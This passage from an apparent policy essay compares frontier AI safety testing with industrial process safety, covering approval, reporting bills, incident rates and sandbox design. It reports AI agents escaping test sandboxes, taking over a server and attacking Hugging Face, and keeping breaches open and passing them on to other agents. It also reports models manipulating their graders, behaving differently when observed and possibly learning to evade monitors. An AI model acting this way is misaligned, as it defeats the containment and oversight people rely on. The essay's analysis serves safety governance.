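| Someone with no stake in the result approves a hazardous run | The leadership must accept the risk; outside auditors should help | OpenAI proposes vetoes for several of its own senior managers | Very little about who approved a particular run |
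| Planners list each protection that is off and what replaces it | Define each agent's boundary and permitted actions | OpenAI and Anthropic say they remove cyber safeguards for hacking tests | Some of the settings in runs that went wrong, but few in the others |
| Barriers hold whatever the tested system does | Allow only listed connections and use machines once | OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access | Outside reviewers found weaknesses, but had not checked the repairs by late October |
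| Someone can stop the run in time | Shut down affected agents automatically | OpenAI says its stop works within 35 seconds | The claim, without an independent timed test |
| Staff find the cause before restarting | Replay the incident and test the controls | OpenAI describes its repairs and gives the date of its restart | The company's account, but not the full case for restarting |
| Operators report accidents and near misses | Report voluntarily beyond any legal duty | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have confirmed break-ins | Break-ins that became public, but hardly any near misses |
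| Operators count runs as well as accidents | Not among the ten headings | Anthropic says how many records it searched | The number of records, but not of runs or hours |

A company could meet most of the criteria in the third column and still be unsafe, because they largely describe intentions. An outsider could ask for the connection list from one recent run, the result of that run's planted escape, and the time from alert to shutdown in the last drill. A company that follows its own rules should have all three on file.

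### No outside approval

The managers who could veto a run at OpenAI all work for the company. OpenAI has also let in four outside assessors, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but assessing safeguards gives them less power than the NRC has through its control over a reactor's licence.

The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that OpenAI's decisions about testing unreleased models fall under commitments the company made to state attorneys general when it restructured. If so, those officials might be able to demand an explanation, though probably only after a test run had failed.

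Compliance documents written for other laws leave a similar gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers California and EU rules, applies to internal use in only some cases. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes the critic Nathan Calvin's stronger charge that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Tests with reduced safeguards happen mostly before release, so rules about public models can miss them.

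### Reporting rules and Senate bill S. 5601

California requires large developers to report some critical safety incidents, but its law focuses on catastrophic risk. Developers have no general federal duty to report an agent that escapes from a test. Several bills would at least partly change that.

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that the bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and it was still a proposal in mid-October. It would apply to companies that hold or seek at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and that either have spent $1 billion on AI research in three years or use a model from a company that has.

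These suppliers would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute national security risk. They would also have to report threats to the security of their models, such as espionage, theft and sabotage. The bill is mainly about people stealing or damaging a model, so it might not cover a model that breaks into someone else's computers during a test. A developer without large Pentagon contracts would be exempt.

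S. 5061 has a number confusingly similar to another bill's. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) describes S. 5061's purpose as better tracking of AI security and safety incidents, and lists no action on it since its introduction in July.

In the House, H.R. 9477 would come closer to filling the gap. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, designated developers would have seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about certain dangerous behaviours and security failures, with penalties of up to $2 million per violation. If such a law had been in force in June and covered the takeover of OpenAI's server, the deadline after the 27 June alert would have been 4 July, three days before the evaluations resumed. Officials would have had a reason to ask about the restart. By August, the bill had not advanced beyond introduction, and it would keep the reports from the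 public.

### Incidents without a count of runs

Even complete reporting of incidents would give only the numerator of an accident rate. The rate also depends on what a company counts in the denominator. Anthropic has published more numbers than most companies. Its first search found three incidents, or one in 47,000 records. Its wider search, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), found four, or one in 120 million.

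The second figure looks about 2,600 times better only because the search included many records from work with little chance of an escape. Neither figure is a rate for tests with reduced safeguards. To report that rate, a developer would have to publish how many such tests it ran, how many agent-hours they took and how many had internet access, along with its control incidents and near misses. None of these figures would help an attacker much, so security is a poor reason to withhold them.

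### A system that looks for gaps

Some engineering rules assume that a system will not search for gaps in its containment, but OpenAI's agents did so in July. This affects the common practice of multiplying failure rates. Suppose a sandbox has three barriers, and an agent has a one in 100 chance of getting past each in any one attempt. If it has to get past all three in the same attempt, its chance is one in a million. But if agents can keep a breach open and pass it on to other agents, they need on average 100 attempts for each barrier, or 300 in total. Each further barrier of this kind then adds 100 attempts to the average instead of multiplying it by 100.

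This weakens any safety case that multiplies failure rates without accounting for whether agents can save their progress. It also gives testers more reason to use each machine only once and delete stored files, because an agent that has to start again must pass all the barriers in one attempt. Near misses matter more too, since an attempted escape shows where later agents may look.

Engineers have experience with intelligent opponents, for example from guarding nuclear plants against sabotage. Guards can study what past saboteurs have done, but a new AI model may find a method that no earlier attacker used.

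### Abilities that only the test reveals

Setting operating limits also requires knowledge that AI developers may not have. In the safety case for a hacking evaluation, staff have to argue that the sandbox will contain a model whose hacking ability they have not yet measured.

They can partly avoid this circularity by relying on barriers that work regardless of the model's skill, such as the absence of any physical connection. They can also assume that the model is as good as the best human attackers and start with a small test. Neither approach gives them proven operating limits. Anthropic acknowledges that its own argument is limited because abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

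Training adds a further difficulty because the model changes during the run. A safety case from the first day may describe a much weaker system than the one in the sandbox a month later. A single approval at the start therefore provides less assurance than it would in a chemical plant, and hold points matter more. At each hold point, staff should test the sandbox against the current version of the model.

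### Many copies, faster than people

Because a petrol tank fills at a known rate, an engineer can work out whether a worker has time to close a valve. With agents, the time available depends on how many are running. If 700 agents are active, as in the attack on Hugging Face, they do 350 agent-hours of work in 30 minutes, compared with less than seven in 35 seconds.

A person, even a well-trained and attentive one, is therefore a weaker compensating measure. Automatic stops become more important, as does limiting the number of agents, which gives everyone more time. People are still needed to decide whether to restart a run.

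AI developers have less excuse than other engineers for restarting a system before they have looked for the cause of a problem. Stopping an agent seldom causes damage, and developers can save its exact state and rerun the same moment hundreds of times, which no aircraft investigator can do.

### When the safeguard changes the result

A model with weakened refusals is partly a different model, so its score doesn't show what the public version will do. A developer needs results from both versions and can't derive one from the other.

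Applying test results to normal service, as engineers do, is therefore less reliable for AI. This makes it more valuable to compare runs that differ in only one safeguard, although two safeguards may interact in ways that separate runs don't reveal. Because models may behave differently under observation, OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to track how often models recognise a test and to set a rate at which the run is blocked (The Indian Express).

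Unlike a petrol tank, a model can also interfere with its own measurement. Anthropic's filing says that models, including its own, have tried to manipulate the systems that grade or oversee them, and that some AI graders have misbehaved too (IBTimes UK). Independent instruments are therefore even more important in AI tests. The agencies recommend checking key facts with people and with models from a different family.

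Repairs need the same caution. If a developer trains a model not to repeat an escape that the monitor caught, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead. The agencies warn against recovery methods that make future misbehaviour harder to detect (National Law Review). In a refinery, the absence of a fault after a repair usually suggests that the repair worked, but after retraining a model, a developer also has to plant a new test case to show that the monitor would still detect the fault.

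### Would heavy rules reduce safety testing?

Developers could object that such rules would make AI more dangerous. They test a model to find out what it can do, and each approval, drill and review leaves less time for testing. If the release date stays fixed, the company learns less before the public gets the model. Small outside testers would suffer most, since they have few staff and may have access for only a few days.

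Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that higher security standards caused OpenAI significant costs and delays, and that a significant number of workloads were still paused in August. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity evaluations before release, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. But the pauses at both companies followed accidents, so careless testing also reduced the amount of testing.

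OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing it covers. With a fixed computing budget, that means about 17 per cent fewer tests. If computing is what limits the work, an 11-day halt like the one that began in September loses as much testing as the added monitoring does in 66 days. Monitoring therefore reduces testing much less than a full halt of the same length. This doesn't prove that monitoring prevents more lost testing than it causes, since OpenAI was already monitoring the run that escaped.

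A regulator can also require test results before a model's release, so that a company gains nothing by skipping tests and must delay the release if safe testing is slow. OpenAI endorsed a similar approach in an essay of 30 November, described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). The company said developers should show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold, under shared standards that keep more cautious companies from falling behind. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If the companies control the body's decisions, its approval will not be independent.

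The objection is strongest against a slow outside review of every test. A small run with an old model on an isolated machine doesn't need one, and would pass the screening described earlier with a short written explanation. A few days of review are reasonable for a run that combines a new model, reduced safeguards and a connection to shared systems. When developers have to put some work on hold, they can also move safety tests to the secured machines first, as OpenAI did in August.
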